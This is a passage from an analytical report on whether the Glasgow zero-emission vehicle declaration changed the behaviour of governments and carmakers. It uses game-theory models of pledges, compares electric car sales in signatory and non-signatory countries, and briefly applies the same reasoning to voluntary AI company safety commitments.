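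The group is stable only if the two remaining signatories would stop contributing when the third leaves. If they carried on, the third would get 2 outside the group without contributing, compared with 0.5 inside, and so would leave. But Ford and General Motors seem unlikely to give up electric cars because Mercedes-Benz left a declaration. So if the Glasgow Declaration holds together, the reason is probably something outside this model, such as signatories wanting to build electric cars anyway or fearing bad publicity.

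### When abstainers take over the business

Displacement, which economists usually call leakage, occurs when abstainers take over activity that signatories give up. Suppose they take over 40% of it. Each act of restraint then benefits every producer by 0.6 instead of 1. Four signatories would each gain 2.4 and lose 2.5, so the smallest workable group rises from three to five, who each gain 3 and lose 2.5. Even with two more producers restraining themselves, the total net gain is 17.5, compared with 22.5 without displacement.

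If the 40% stays fixed, the tenth producer would want to join once the other nine had, because joining would end the displacement and raise its own gain from 5.4 to 7.5. In practice, though, a single abstainer could hardly make up 40% of what nine others had given up, so the figure should shrink as the group grows.

Displacement probably matters more than free-riding for carmakers. A government benefits from a cooler climate whoever cuts emissions, but Toyota gains little as a company when Ford stops selling petrol cars, except that some of Ford's customers may buy a Toyota instead. A carmaker that declines to sign is mainly protecting its own sales, and perhaps trying to win those that signatories give up. Barrett's model therefore describes the governments on the Glasgow list better than the companies.

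Rivals may also respond to restraint by slowing down. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three AI companies that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. Each puts half of its computing power into developing stronger models. If one company cuts that share almost to zero, its two rivals cut theirs to 35%. The probability of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that would result if the same limit bound all three. The 75% is an assumption borrowed from a scenario, and Gan notes that with a smaller prize, rivals could respond to modest restraint by speeding up.

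Gan also applied the model to the White House accord of September 2026, which requires controls and audits but does not limit the speed of development. If every company raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. It would fall further if the companies did not respond by developing stronger models faster. A pledge that covers one part of a company's behaviour can therefore lose some of its effect when the company changes another part, and counting signatories would not reveal that loss.

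### Producers of different sizes

Real producers differ in size, which changes who has reason to act. Suppose three of the ten producers merge. The merged company receives three producers' shares of the benefit, so it gains 3 from each unit of restraint instead of 1. If it holds back all three of its units, it loses 7.5 and gains 9, so it would do so without any pledge. Free-riding should be most tempting to small producers, which bear the full loss from their own restraint and receive only a small share of the benefit.

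*Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy* (Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues, 2022) models climate agreements among countries that differ only in population. At most two countries join an agreement, and the largest is always one of them. A country with more than twice the population of the next largest acts alone. If free-riding were the main reason for weak climate policy, larger countries should therefore have higher carbon prices.

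Schmidt and colleagues tested the prediction that larger countries have higher carbon prices on 195 countries, mostly with data for 2020, and found no such pattern. The result held when they left out China and India, looked only at Europe, or allowed for differences in income and pollution. The theory implies that the United States should have a carbon price about 33 times Sweden's, but the actual averages were $0.73 a tonne in the United States and $67.40 in Sweden. Carbon prices are only one kind of climate policy, so countries that rely on subsidies or emission standards will look lax on this measure. Even so, the result makes it harder to treat every refusal as free-riding. Schmidt and colleagues suggest other explanations, including fear of losing business to foreign competitors, lobbying and weak public support.

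The Glasgow Declaration does not fit the prediction that the largest players will join either. China, the largest car market, and Toyota and Volkswagen, the two largest carmakers, stayed out, while Cape Verde and El Salvador signed. Differences in cost explain this better, since going electric costs more and cuts emissions less in the kinds of market that Toyota and Volkswagen cited as reasons for not signing.

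*Model of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations* (2010), which applies the theory to space debris, notes, citing earlier research, that differences in cost and benefit can also make a stable group larger. But Grabisch and colleagues describe a model by Pavlova and de Zeeuw in which large groups form only by including countries that contribute little to the common good, so emissions hardly fall as the agreement gains members. Something similar happened in Glasgow, where the many governments that signed covered little of the world car market.

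### Promises that bind only if enough others join

A minimum-participation clause makes a pledge binding only once a set number of producers have signed. If that number is seven in the example of ten producers without displacement, each of the seven gets 4.5 by signing and nothing by staying out, because the pledge would then lapse. All seven therefore sign, and the total net gain rises from 22.5 to 52.5.

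The producers that intend to stay out also favor the clause, since each of them gets 7 for free instead of 3. *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, by Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, examines why countries tempted to free-ride would accept such a constraint. In its model, the countries set the minimum themselves before deciding whether to sign. The resulting group is more than trivially small but need not include every country, which helps explain why countries in the model agree on a minimum even when some of them don't intend to join.

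A minimum-participation clause works only if the signatories would abandon the agreement when too few producers join. Suppose the minimum is seven, six have signed and the seventh refuses. The six would each gain 3.5 by going ahead anyway, so the seventh has reason to wait for them to drop the condition. Setting the minimum at ten gives the best result in theory, but it also lets one producer with an unrelated grievance block the agreement. Almost all international environmental treaties set a minimum, but researchers knew little about how well this works, according to *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015), a laboratory study of the mechanism.

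The Glasgow Declaration set no minimum level of participation. Carmakers' pledges applied whether or not Toyota signed or any government built chargers. A clause making their 2035 target conditional on the main markets joining would have addressed one of the industry's complaints, but with China, the United States and Germany outside, the target might never have taken effect.

Some AI companies have written looser conditions into their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, since its contribution to the risk would be small. Meta's threshold applied only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario, so it might not apply if a competitor had a similar model. These conditions keep a careful company from falling behind less careful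 competitors. But neither specifies how many companies must join before the commitment becomes binding, so they give rivals little reason to join, and each company can use another's lower standard to justify lowering its own.

### Easy promises and selection effects

A pledge can also hold together because it asks for very little. In the 1990s, several scholars of international law observed that states mostly keep their treaties even though they are hardly ever punished for breaking them, and concluded that enforcement was not very important. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* with a story about a school board member who wants to know whether cutting orchestra rehearsals does any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and fifteen in a district that hasn't. Both orchestras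 make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, overlooking that her own orchestra may have switched to easier music.

Governments likewise choose which treaties to write, and rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break. Downs and colleagues therefore wanted to know a treaty's depth of cooperation, which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what states would have done, so Downs and colleagues suggested comparing the treaty's terms with the situation at signing or with the trend of earlier years, though they admitted that both measures are crude. A demanding promise that everyone ignores has depth but no additionality, because it changes nothing.

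Deep promises need enforcement. In one game-theory example, two countries with tariffs of 100% agree to reduce them. The threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to prevent cheating on a 5% cut. But even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal as the cut gets deeper.

The historical evidence that Downs and colleagues offer is suggestive but not conclusive. The SALT II arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50–70%, roughly as both sides had planned. Most of the early cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that required them. But the arms treaties around the end of the Cold War, which made deep cuts with little enforcement, are evidence against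 their theory. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was collapsing, so those cuts may not have been as deep as they look. This may well be right, but if they can always revise their estimate of what would have happened without a treaty, no treaty could count as evidence against the theory.

Applied to the Glasgow Declaration, this argument implies that a high rate of kept promises in 2035 would not show that the pledge worked. General Motors and Volvo Cars had announced their targets before signing, so if they meet them, they may only be doing what they already planned to do.

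Selection effects distort comparisons between signatories and abstainers. Suppose signatories were heading for 40% zero-emission sales and abstainers for 20%, with or without a pledge. A researcher who compares them later will find a gap of 20 percentage points, none of which the pledge caused. Selection can also hide a real effect. If the companies with the worst records sign to repair their image, they may improve because of the pledge and still trail the abstainers.

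### Clubs, sanctions and leaders

The most direct objection to Barrett's pessimism is that signing can bring private rewards. A producer that joins the group of three gains 1 from its own restraint but loses 2.5, so it is 1.5 worse off than if it stayed out. Any reward for members worth more than 1.5 would bring in all ten producers, and so would a reputational penalty of that size for abstainers.

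The political scientists Potoski and Prakash argued in 2005 that some voluntary programmes work as clubs. Members share a good name that outsiders cannot use, and one member's use of it leaves no less for the others. They studied ISO 14001, an international standard for how companies manage their environmental effects, and argued that in a successful club, the value of the shared name covers the cost of doing more than members would have done alone.

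This requires customers, investors or regulators to reward restraint, not just signing. If signing is enough, a producer can collect the reward of 1.5 without giving up the 2.5. A club therefore needs entry conditions and checks, which put companies off. Coglianese and Nash found that the American government programmes offering the largest regulatory benefits tend to have the fewest members, which they trace to how agencies design the programmes. The Glasgow Declaration was easy to join and had no reporting or checks, so signing it probably did less for the reputation of a carmaker that was keeping the pledge. Yet signing must have had some drawback, or Toyota and Volkswagen would have had little reason to refuse. They may have feared blame for missing the target, or doubted that signing would help forestall regulation.

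An exit cost has a narrower effect. Grabisch and colleagues found that it can lead to a larger stable group. In the ten-producer example, an exit cost above 1.5 would hold together any group that had already formed, but it would not persuade an outsider to join. The Glasgow Declaration has no exit cost, as Cambodia's departure showed.

A small group of signatories can also draw in the other producers by penalising those who stay out. Suppose each signatory's trade restrictions reduce every abstainer's payoff by 0.6. Three signatories then reduce it by 1.8, more than the 1.5 an abstainer saves by staying out, so a fourth producer joins. Each new member raises the penalty for those still outside, until all ten have joined.

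Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999) credits the Montreal Protocol's threat of trade restrictions with discouraging countries from staying out. This partly conflicts with the view that the protocol only recorded what countries already planned to do. Both could be true at different times, because governments renegotiated the treaty repeatedly and the early cuts were the easy ones.

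The Glasgow signatories did not threaten abstainers with trade restrictions or any other penalty. Trade restrictions also harm the countries that impose them, so abstainers may not believe such a threat. Barrett argued that the Montreal Protocol's threat was credible because production would otherwise have moved to outsiders. That displacement makes restraint less effective, but it gives signatories a reason to carry out their threat. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) doubted that strong trade restrictions would be as credible or legitimate in a climate treaty.

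Some arguments for voluntary AI pledges also depend on penalties. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) modelled developers who can choose whether to commit to safe conduct. Society benefited in every short-race scenario, but the model assumed that other developers or an institution would punish those who broke that commitment.

Leaders may draw others in without penalties if their own investment lowers the cost of restraint, as happens when growing production makes batteries cheaper. Once the cost in the ten-producer example falls below 1, every producer holds back out of self-interest, including those that never sign. The pledge deserves some of the credit if it led the leaders to invest sooner.

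In some cases, no producer wants to free-ride. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two AI firms that choose how fast to develop when a disaster could end both firms' profits. When the danger is low, only racing is stable. When it is high, racing is not stable, and restraint is stable without a pledge. In between, both are stable, because each firm prefers to hold back if the other does. A pledge would matter most in this middle range, where it could move the firms from racing to restraint. However, Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities from each other for a time. The model also has only two firms, and Barrett warned that cooperation among three or more is a very different problem.

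### How to tell a change from a record

These theories lead to different expectations about what signatories and abstainers should do after a pledge.

| What to observe | If the pledge changed behaviour | If the pledge recorded existing plans |
|---|---|---|
| Trend around the signing date | Signatories move faster than their earlier trend | Signatories continue on their earlier trend |
| Signatories with no earlier plan | They pull ahead of similar abstainers | They stay level with similar abstainers |
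| Rising costs or falling demand | Signatories keep their targets longer than abstainers that had announced similar ones | Both groups retreat at about the same rate |
| A broken promise or a departure | The signatory loses custom, investment or standing | Little happens |
| Proposals for firm dates and checks | Most signatories accept them | Signatories resist or leave |

The pledge may also change what abstainers sell. If displacement is large, they should sell more petrol cars in the markets that signatories give up, and counting only signatories' sales will exaggerate the benefit. If signatories make electric cars cheaper for everyone, abstainers should catch up, and comparing the two groups will make the pledge look useless even though it worked. Comparing the sales of Ford, which signed, with those of Volkswagen, which did not, therefore cannot show whether the pledge worked without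 evidence about what each company had planned and why those plans changed.

Rising costs are the most useful test of a company's promise. While electric cars are profitable, a carmaker that feels bound by its signature will act the same way as one that only wants the profit. The two should behave differently once keeping the promise loses them money.

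## Electric car sales in signatory and non-signatory countries

If the Glasgow Declaration changed what governments do, zero-emission sales in the signatory countries should have risen faster than they otherwise would have. In their 2026 assessment, Hoppe and Scheewel compared signatories and non-signatories by the average number of percentage points that the zero-emission share of new car and van sales gained each year between 2021 and 2025. They excluded plug-in hybrids, as the declaration does. They then compared each country's average gain with the constant yearly gain it would need to get from its 2021 share to 100% by its target year.

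### Growth since 2021 and the growth the targets need

By 2025, ZEVs made up about 15% of new sales in advanced economies and 5% in developing economies other than China. To reach 100%, that share would have to rise by 8.5 percentage points a year until 2035 in advanced economies and by about 6.3 points a year until 2040 in the developing economies.

Hoppe and Scheewel charted electric car sales in ten signatory countries and ten abstainers, most of them large car markets. None of the signatories was on track, though the leaders, Britain, France and Turkey, were close. The signatories gained between 0.6 and 4.4 percentage points a year, but each needed at least 5.2. Among the abstainers, only China moved fast enough, gaining 6.8 points a year against the 4.5 it needed. None of the other nine, which include Germany, Japan and the United States, gained more than 3.5.

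The abstainers had accepted no targets, so Hoppe and Scheewel gave them a benchmark meant to match the signatories' commitments, but it looks lenient. A country starting from zero in 2021 needs to gain 7.1 percentage points a year to reach 100% by 2035, but only 5.3 to reach it by 2040. No abstainer in the chart needs more than 5.3, so all ten appear to have the 2040 date, even rich countries such as Germany and Japan. Seven of the ten signatories have the 2035 date. China would also meet a 2035 benchmark, which would require about 6.1 points a year.

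The Accelerating to Zero Coalition puts the 2025 electric share of car sales at 89% in Norway, 66% in Denmark and 60% in the Netherlands, all of them signatories. These figures include plug-in hybrids, but Norway is far ahead of China with or without them. Hoppe and Scheewel's conclusion that China is outperforming all other countries in both recent growth and current market share can therefore only be true of large markets.

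The median signatory in the chart gained just over 2 points a year and the median abstainer just over 1, but the signatories as a group are behind the world average for electric share, largely because China raises that average so much. According to the coalition, signatory countries bought about 3.6 million electric cars and vans in 2025, 30% more than the year before, and made up 23% of the world market. If that market is roughly 90 million vehicles a year, about 17% of the signatories' new vehicles were electric. The world average for cars was one in four, according to Down To Earth's *Electric vehicle sales projected to reach 23 million globally in 2026*, which reported figures from the International Energy Agency.

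A straight line is also a crude measure, because sales of a new technology usually start slowly and then speed up. British law, for example, raises the required electric share from 38% in 2027 to 80% in 2030, an average of 14 points a year. A country below its line in 2025 could still reach its target, so these results are better evidence of progress so far than of which countries will keep the promise.

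### Different starting points

Hoppe and Scheewel also plotted each country's ZEV share in 2021, when the declaration was launched, against a score for how well its government functions. The signatories were scattered across the chart. Several countries with high electric shares had stayed out, and others with hardly any electric cars had joined. Hoppe and Scheewel infer that governments joined mainly to send a political signal or to build a domestic electric-car industry. The chart shows that neither a mature market nor a capable government was a condition for signing, but evidence of motives would have to come from the governments themselves.

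These differences are a selection effect, so the gap between the two medians cannot be attributed to the declaration. In 2017, four years before Glasgow, Norway set a target of 100% electric sales by 2025 and backed it with large tax breaks. It would almost certainly have reached a high share of electric sales without the declaration.

Turkey is a more promising place to look for an effect, because it had made no such commitment before. The coalition reports that Turkey's electric sales rose by 151% in 2025, to about 242,000. But Turkey signed under clause B, which sets no date, and the coalition attributes the rise to an industrial strategy centred on Togg, a state-backed carmaker that had 16% of the country's electric sales. Togg was founded in 2018, three years before the declaration. Guaranteed public purchases and tax rates that favour electric cars also helped. The declaration may have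 strengthened the government's resolve, but these measures could account for the rise without it.

New Zealand also made a new commitment. Coughlan reported in *Officials warn New Zealand will fail clean car pledge* that existing policies would leave the country well short of the goal, and that officials thought it would fail without bold new ones. A pledge that goes beyond existing policies has depth, but it has additionality only if the new policies follow.

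Comparing France and Germany is fairer than most comparisons because both are large, rich car producers under the same EU rules. France joined the declaration in 2022, but Germany never did. In October 2026, electric cars took 41% of the French market and 37% of the German one, according to *Cutting ZEV Mandate will increase cost of living and harm climate targets* (Allan, 2026). Britain, which launched the declaration, was at 26.6%. Monthly figures fluctuate, and taxes and subsidies differ between the three countries. Still, if signing itself had a large effect, Germany would probably not be so close to France and so far ahead of Britain.

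A better test would match each signatory with a non-signatory whose electric car sales had followed the same trend before 2021. China, the most important non-signatory, has no obvious match among the signatories.

### Chile and Kenya

Chile set its 2035 target a month before the declaration, so signing cannot have caused the target but might have helped keep it in place. In 2022 the government put the target into practice with new fuel-economy standards and a road-tax exemption for electric cars. It has since promised emission-free public transport by 2040, and the country has become a leader in electric buses, which the declaration does not cover.

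Private cars have been slower to change. Although Chile signed the declaration early and has high ambitions, Hoppe and Scheewel put its ZEV share at only 2.5% in 2025, and they cite experts who think the country needs further policies to meet its target. The coalition's figure, which includes plug-in hybrids, is 3%, triple the previous year's.

Kenya, which gained technical assistance by signing, provides better evidence that the pledge had an effect. After the Glasgow conference, the government updated its national climate plan to emphasise electric transport, and in February 2026 it launched a National Electric Mobility Policy. The declaration may have helped, though a government already interested in electric transport might have taken the same steps without it.

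The results are hard to see in car sales. About 90% of Kenya's registered electric vehicles are two-wheelers, and the coalition has no sales data for the country's cars. The policy relies on tax incentives whose future is now in doubt. Hoppe and Scheewel note that electric vehicles have since spread faster in Rwanda, which signed the declaration, and in Ethiopia, which did not sign but banned imports of petrol and diesel cars in 2024.

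The UK government launched a support package for emerging markets at the 2022 conference, with donors including the United States, Germany and Japan, which had all refused to sign the declaration.

### How much carbon the declaration could save

Forecasts of the declaration's effect in 2030 differ more than sixfold, mostly because they measure different things. The figures are in billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (GtCO2e), which expresses each greenhouse gas as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect.

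| Forecast for 2030 | What it counts | Signatories only | Whole world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Action Tracker, 2021 | Cuts beyond countries' existing pledges and targets | Under 0.1 | 0.75 |
| Roelfsema and colleagues, 2026 | Cuts beyond policies already in law, if the goals are fully met | 0.27 | 0.6 |
| Kuramochi and colleagues, 2024 | Cuts from bringing road-transport initiatives into line with net zero | 0.6 | 1.1 |

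Climate Action Tracker, a research project that assesses governments' climate plans, published its estimate during the Glasgow conference. The analysis covered only governments that had signed by 10 November and counted only emissions cuts they had not already planned, according to The National's *Cop26 pledges on coal, cars, forests and methane will have limited impact* (2021). Niklas Höhne of the NewClimate Institute, a partner in the project, told the newspaper it was "not surprising" that the pledges at first added little to national targets.

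The NewClimate Institute (2022) reached a similar result for twelve initiatives launched around the Glasgow conference. In theory they could have cut 2030 emissions by 11 GtCO2e, but the signatories' own contribution was small because many had already included the same action in their national plans. Climate Action Tracker (2022) acknowledged that this overlap is hard to measure, so "under 0.1" should be taken to mean only that the amount is small.

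*From Agenda to Action* (Roelfsema, Harmsen and colleagues, 2026) uses a different baseline from Climate Action Tracker's. It includes only policies that governments have enacted, and the paper's scenarios assume that signatories achieve every goal in full. If a government had announced a 2035 target before Glasgow but never passed a law to meet it, the paper would count the emission cuts from meeting that target as a gain from the initiative, while Climate Action Tracker would not. The paper also models the declaration together with a second transport initiative from the same conference.

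Roelfsema and colleagues' computer model could not represent a pledge directly, so they made drivers switch to electric cars by adding a cost that stood in for measures such as carbon dioxide and efficiency standards. The 0.27 figure is therefore an estimate of what regulation could do if governments used it to meet their pledges. The researchers doubt that governments can meet the targets without more legislation.

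Hoppe and Scheewel list all three forecasts but use the largest in their summary, which puts the potential of the signatory countries at about 0.6 GtCO2e, or 7% of current transport emissions. That is a reasonable estimate of what is at stake. Climate Action Tracker's forecast is the best of the three for measuring additionality because it at least tries to subtract what governments had already promised.

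The Accelerating to Zero Coalition's own totals are larger because they cover many years. It earlier estimated that the 41 countries that had then signed could prevent nearly 5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by keeping their pledge. Its 2025 estimate, which Hoppe and Scheewel also list, is 33 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent between 2024 and 2050. But 22 billion of that comes from policies governments have already adopted and 11 billion from policies they are planning, so the total is weak evidence of the declaration's effect.

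### China's credits and Europe's standard

The International Energy Agency lists the declaration in its catalogue of electric-vehicle policies as an "objective", a separate category from legislation. In most large markets, legislation is a simpler explanation for the growth in sales than the declaration.

China paid subsidies to buyers of electric cars from about 2010 until the end of 2022, and has exempted them from all or part of the purchase tax since 2014. Since 2019 it has also required carmakers to earn credits by making electric cars or plug-in hybrids. Companies that earn too few must buy them from rivals with a surplus. These policies all began before the declaration and worked without an international pledge, although cheap batteries and fierce competition among Chinese carmakers probably explain much of the recent growth in sales.

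In July 2021, four months before the declaration, the European Commission proposed that new cars should emit no carbon dioxide from 2035. The European Parliament approved the law in February 2023. Germany's refusal to sign the declaration was a poor guide to what it would accept as law. It had refused partly because the declaration ruled out synthetic fuels, yet in June 2022 it agreed with the other member states on the 2035 date, while asking the Commission to consider such fuels.

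Until 2035, each carmaker must keep the average emissions of its new cars across the EU below a limit that falls in steps. The limit tightened in 2025, and European electric car sales rose by more than 30% that year, to 4.2 million. Down To Earth attributes the rise largely to the stricter rules, along with other policies and growing demand. Because the limit applies to the EU-wide average, a company that sells more electric cars in the Netherlands because of a Dutch policy can sell more petrol cars in Italy and still comply. Higher electric car sales in a signatory country may therefore do little to reduce Europe's total emissions.

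The EU has since loosened these rules. In early 2025 it allowed carmakers to average their emissions over three years, from 2025 to 2027, and the Commission later proposed cutting exhaust emissions by 90% in 2035 instead of 100%, with credits for low-carbon fuels and green steel making up the rest. Salisbury (2026) reported in *EU committee weakens 2035 car emissions target* that a committee of the European Parliament voted in November 2026 to ease the target further than the Commission had proposed. The committee vote does not change the law, but if either version passes, EU law will no longer require what France, Spain and the other EU signatories promised in the declaration.

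### Britain's sales mandate

Since January 2024, Britain has required carmakers to sell a rising share of electric cars or face fines. The government announced this mandate in October 2021, shortly before the Glasgow conference. The headline share is 33% for 2026, 38% for 2027 and 80% for 2030, but a carmaker can meet part of its quota through allowances for carbon dioxide. According to Allan, Nigel Topping, who chairs the Climate Change Committee, the government's independent adviser, puts the share that carmakers actually need in 2026 at about 25%. October's 26.6% was just above that, which suggests that carmakers are selling roughly as many electric cars as the law requires.

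Topping considers the mandate effective, but the carmakers' trade association argues that the mandate "compels supply, but it cannot compel demand", and credits the growth to manufacturers' investment, discounts and government incentives (SMMT, 2026). The two explanations overlap, because a company that would otherwise pay a fine has good reason to offer a discount.

The government may change the mandate. From August to October, the Department for Transport sought views on the yearly targets in its *Zero emission vehicle mandate review* (2026). Ingham (2026), in *Burnham hands EV targets decision to Haigh over wife's industry links*, reported that the Treasury wanted to cut the 2030 target to 50% and that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had passed the decision to Louise Haigh. Two weeks later, Salisbury (2026), in *Reports suggest government set to cut 2030 EV sales target to 60%*, relayed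 reports suggesting a cut to 60%. Burnham said there was no decision yet, according to Robinson, in *No decision yet on ZEV Mandate electric car sales targets relaxation*, and the government had not published its conclusions by 18 November.

A lower target for 2030 would not breach the declaration, which sets no date before 2035. But Britain would then have to raise the zero-emission share of new car sales faster, from 50% or 60% to 100% in five years.

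### Reversals in the United States and Canada

The United States, which never signed, has withdrawn most of its federal support for electric cars. Congress ended a tax credit of up to $7,500 for buyers after September 2025, and in February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency repealed its greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles. Congress also voted in 2025 to revoke California's permission to require 100% zero-emission sales by 2035. California, which signed the declaration as a state, has fought the federal government in court. *Vehicle emissions fight score update* (Dow, 2026), an openly partisan account on the electric-car site Electrek, reported in September that a court in Washington had blocked the latest federal attempt to stop the state's clean-air standards.

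Canada is the more revealing case because it signed the declaration. It had a national target of 100% zero-emission sales by 2035, which matched the declaration's date for leading markets. The Accelerating to Zero Coalition reports that Canada has repealed that target and now aims for 75% by 2035 and 90% by 2040. These targets fall short of the declaration's goal whether or not Canada counts as a leading market. The government could still argue that it is "working towards" 100%, and Canada remained a signatory in June 2026.

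Canada's car industry depends heavily on sales to the United States, so the American retreat probably made the old target harder to defend. A pledge should matter most under such pressure, but Canada abandoned the target despite having signed.

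## What carmakers did after signing or refusing

Like Canada, several carmakers have weakened a target while staying on the list of signatories. Of the six large carmakers that signed in 2021, Ford, General Motors (GM), Mercedes-Benz, Volvo Cars and Jaguar Land Rover have each loosened or postponed at least one electric target. BYD, the sixth, stopped making petrol-only cars four months after it signed. The natural comparison is with six large carmakers that declined to sign: Toyota, Volkswagen, Hyundai-Kia, Stellantis, BMW and Renault.

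### Sales and targets at twelve carmakers

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), which runs the declaration's secretariat, rates the largest carmakers every year. *The Global Automaker Rating 2024/2025* (Shen, Fadhil and colleagues, 2025) scored 21 of them on their 2024 sales in six major markets. The score is roughly the percentage of a company's sales that were ZEVs, with each plug-in hybrid counted as a fraction of a ZEV. The ICCT rates whole groups, so Volvo's score is that of its parent, Geely, and Jaguar Land Rover's is that of Tata Motors.

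| Company | Signed | ZEV sales score, 2024 | Earlier electric aim | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYD | Yes | 75 | End petrol-only cars | Did so in March 2022; about half its sales are plug-in hybrids |
| Volvo Cars (Geely) | Yes | 42 | Only battery-electric by 2030 | 90–100% battery-electric or plug-in hybrid by 2030 |
| Mercedes-Benz | Yes | 14 | Fully electric by 2030, market conditions allowing | Up to 50% battery-electric or plug-in hybrid by 2030 |
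| Jaguar Land Rover (Tata) | Yes | 9 | Jaguar all battery-electric by 2025; Land Rover 60% by 2030 | Jaguar's relaunch postponed; Land Rover's target kept, with fewer models by 2026 |
| GM | Yes | 6 | Only ZEVs by 2035 | 2030 target cut; only ZEVs in leading markets by 2035 and worldwide by 2040 |
| Ford | Yes | 5 | Only battery-electric in Europe by 2030 | European target delayed; same long-term dates as GM |
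| BMW | No | 19 | A target for its Mini brand | Mini's target cut or dropped in 2024 |
| Volkswagen | No | 10 | Only battery-electric in Europe by 2035 | No worldwide date for 100% as of 2025 |
| Renault | No | 9 | A target for its Dacia brand | Dacia's target cut or dropped in 2024 |
| Stellantis | No | 8 | Alfa Romeo electric by 2027; Opel in Europe by 2028 | Group's 2030 target cut in 2025 |
| Hyundai-Kia | No | 7 | A partial target | Raised slightly in 2024 |
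| Toyota | No | 2 | No date for 100% | No date for 100% as of 2025 |

The signatories average 25 and the abstainers 9, but most of the gap comes from BYD and Geely. Without BYD, the other five signatories average 15. Geely's score is a poor measure of Volvo, which is only one of its brands. Replacing it with Volvo's own battery-electric share in mid-2024, 26%, lowers the average of the five to 12. Ford, GM, Mercedes-Benz and Tata average 8.5, slightly less than the abstainers.

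These figures are levels, but testing the declaration's effect requires changes since 2021. The ICCT began its rating after the declaration, so it has no earlier baseline. The Accelerating to Zero Coalition has tracked the signatories' combined share of battery-electric cars and plug-in hybrids since then. Between 2022 and 2025, that share rose from 31% to 46% at Volvo, from 15% to 22% at Mercedes-Benz, from 12% to 19% at GM, from 15% to 17% at Jaguar Land Rover and from 5% to 7% at Ford. These five carmakers gained an average of 6.6 percentage points in three years. Including BYD lowers the average to about 5.5, because BYD was already close to 100% in 2022. The world's electric share grew by about 5 points in 2025 alone, from one new vehicle in five to one in four, according to the ICCT's *Legacy global automakers falter in ambition despite momentum in the EV transition* (2026).

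The coalition does not track the abstainers, so no matching three-year average exists for them, but the ICCT's scores allow a comparison over shorter periods. In 2024 the sales score rose for four of the six signatories' groups but for only one abstainer, BMW, which favours the signatories. The difference did not last into 2025. The ICCT's *The Global Automaker Rating 2025* (2026) found that 21 of 22 carmakers raised their share that year. The exception must be Tesla, which was already at 100%, so all twelve groups in the table improved.

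Signatories have done somewhat better on promises than on sales. The six average 75 out of 100 for the strength of their electric targets in 2024 and the abstainers 69, although Stellantis, an abstainer, had the only perfect score. The NewClimate Institute (2025) assessed five of the companies and judged the progress of all five inadequate. Trellis' *Automotive giants are called out for fuzzy net-zero plans* (2025) reported that only GM had a sales target compatible with limiting warming to 1.5°C. Ford's target date was later, Stellantis's target covered only one region, and Volkswagen and Toyota had no target for 100% zero-emission sales. GM's spending did not match its target. Shen and colleagues gave GM 9 points out of 100 and Ford 11 for investment in ZEVs per vehicle sold, about the same as Toyota's 10.

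### Volvo and Mercedes-Benz loosen their goals for 2030

Mercedes-Benz retreated first. In July 2021, four months before the declaration, it said it aimed to be fully electric by the end of the decade "where market conditions allow", a condition Motor1 noted in the company's strategy document. It also expected battery-electric cars and plug-in hybrids to make up half its sales by 2025. *Mercedes gets cold feet about electrification timing* (newmobility.news, 2024) reported that in February 2024 the company moved the 50% target to the second half of the decade and changed it to "up to" 50%. Mercedes dropped its all-electric goal for 2030 but kept its aim of being carbon-neutral by 2039.

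Mercedes-Benz's chief executive, Ola Källenius, told investors that it made no sense to hit the number artificially by "pushing product into the market", according to Autocar's *Mercedes-Benz to continue combustion car sales “well into 2030s”*. He also said that electric cars were many years from costing the same as petrol ones. Yet Motor1's figures show that the company's battery-electric sales had just risen 61% in a year to 240,668, which works out at about 12% of its cars. Demand was growing, but far too slowly to reach 100% by 2030, and each electric car cost more to build than the petrol car it replaced.

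Volvo followed in September 2024. Its 2021 plan was for half its sales to be fully electric by 2025 and all of them by 2030. It now aimed for 90–100% of its 2030 sales to be fully electric or plug-in hybrids, and any remainder could be mild hybrids, which run on petrol with a little electrical help. The company blamed the slow spread of chargers, the withdrawal of government incentives in some markets, and new tariffs on electric cars. It said that it still aimed to become fully electric in the long term and that its investment plans would hardly change.

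Volvo also lowered its expectation for 2025 to 50–60% of sales, including plug-in hybrids. The coalition's figure for that year is 46%, which is below even the lowered range. In September 2026, Volvo announced a plan to double its market share, with 13 new models by 2030 and a larger role for combustion technology again (ntv's *Volvo startet größte Modelloffensive seiner Geschichte* (2026)).

The Accelerating to Zero Coalition's review of 2025 understates Volvo's retreat from its original plan. The coalition describes the new goal as allowing "up to 10%" plug-in hybrids. Volvo's statement sets no such limit, so the company could meet the goal with mostly plug-in hybrids. The coalition also credits Volvo with meeting its 2025 climate target early, by cutting carbon dioxide emissions per car by 31% from their 2018 level. But Volvo had lowered that target from 40% to 30–35% in the September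 2024 announcement.

### Write-downs at Ford and General Motors

Ford is a good case for testing whether signing changed what any large carmaker did, because it had more to change than most signatories. Before Glasgow, it had planned to end petrol and diesel sales only in Europe. The declaration extended its promise to other leading markets, presumably including the United States.

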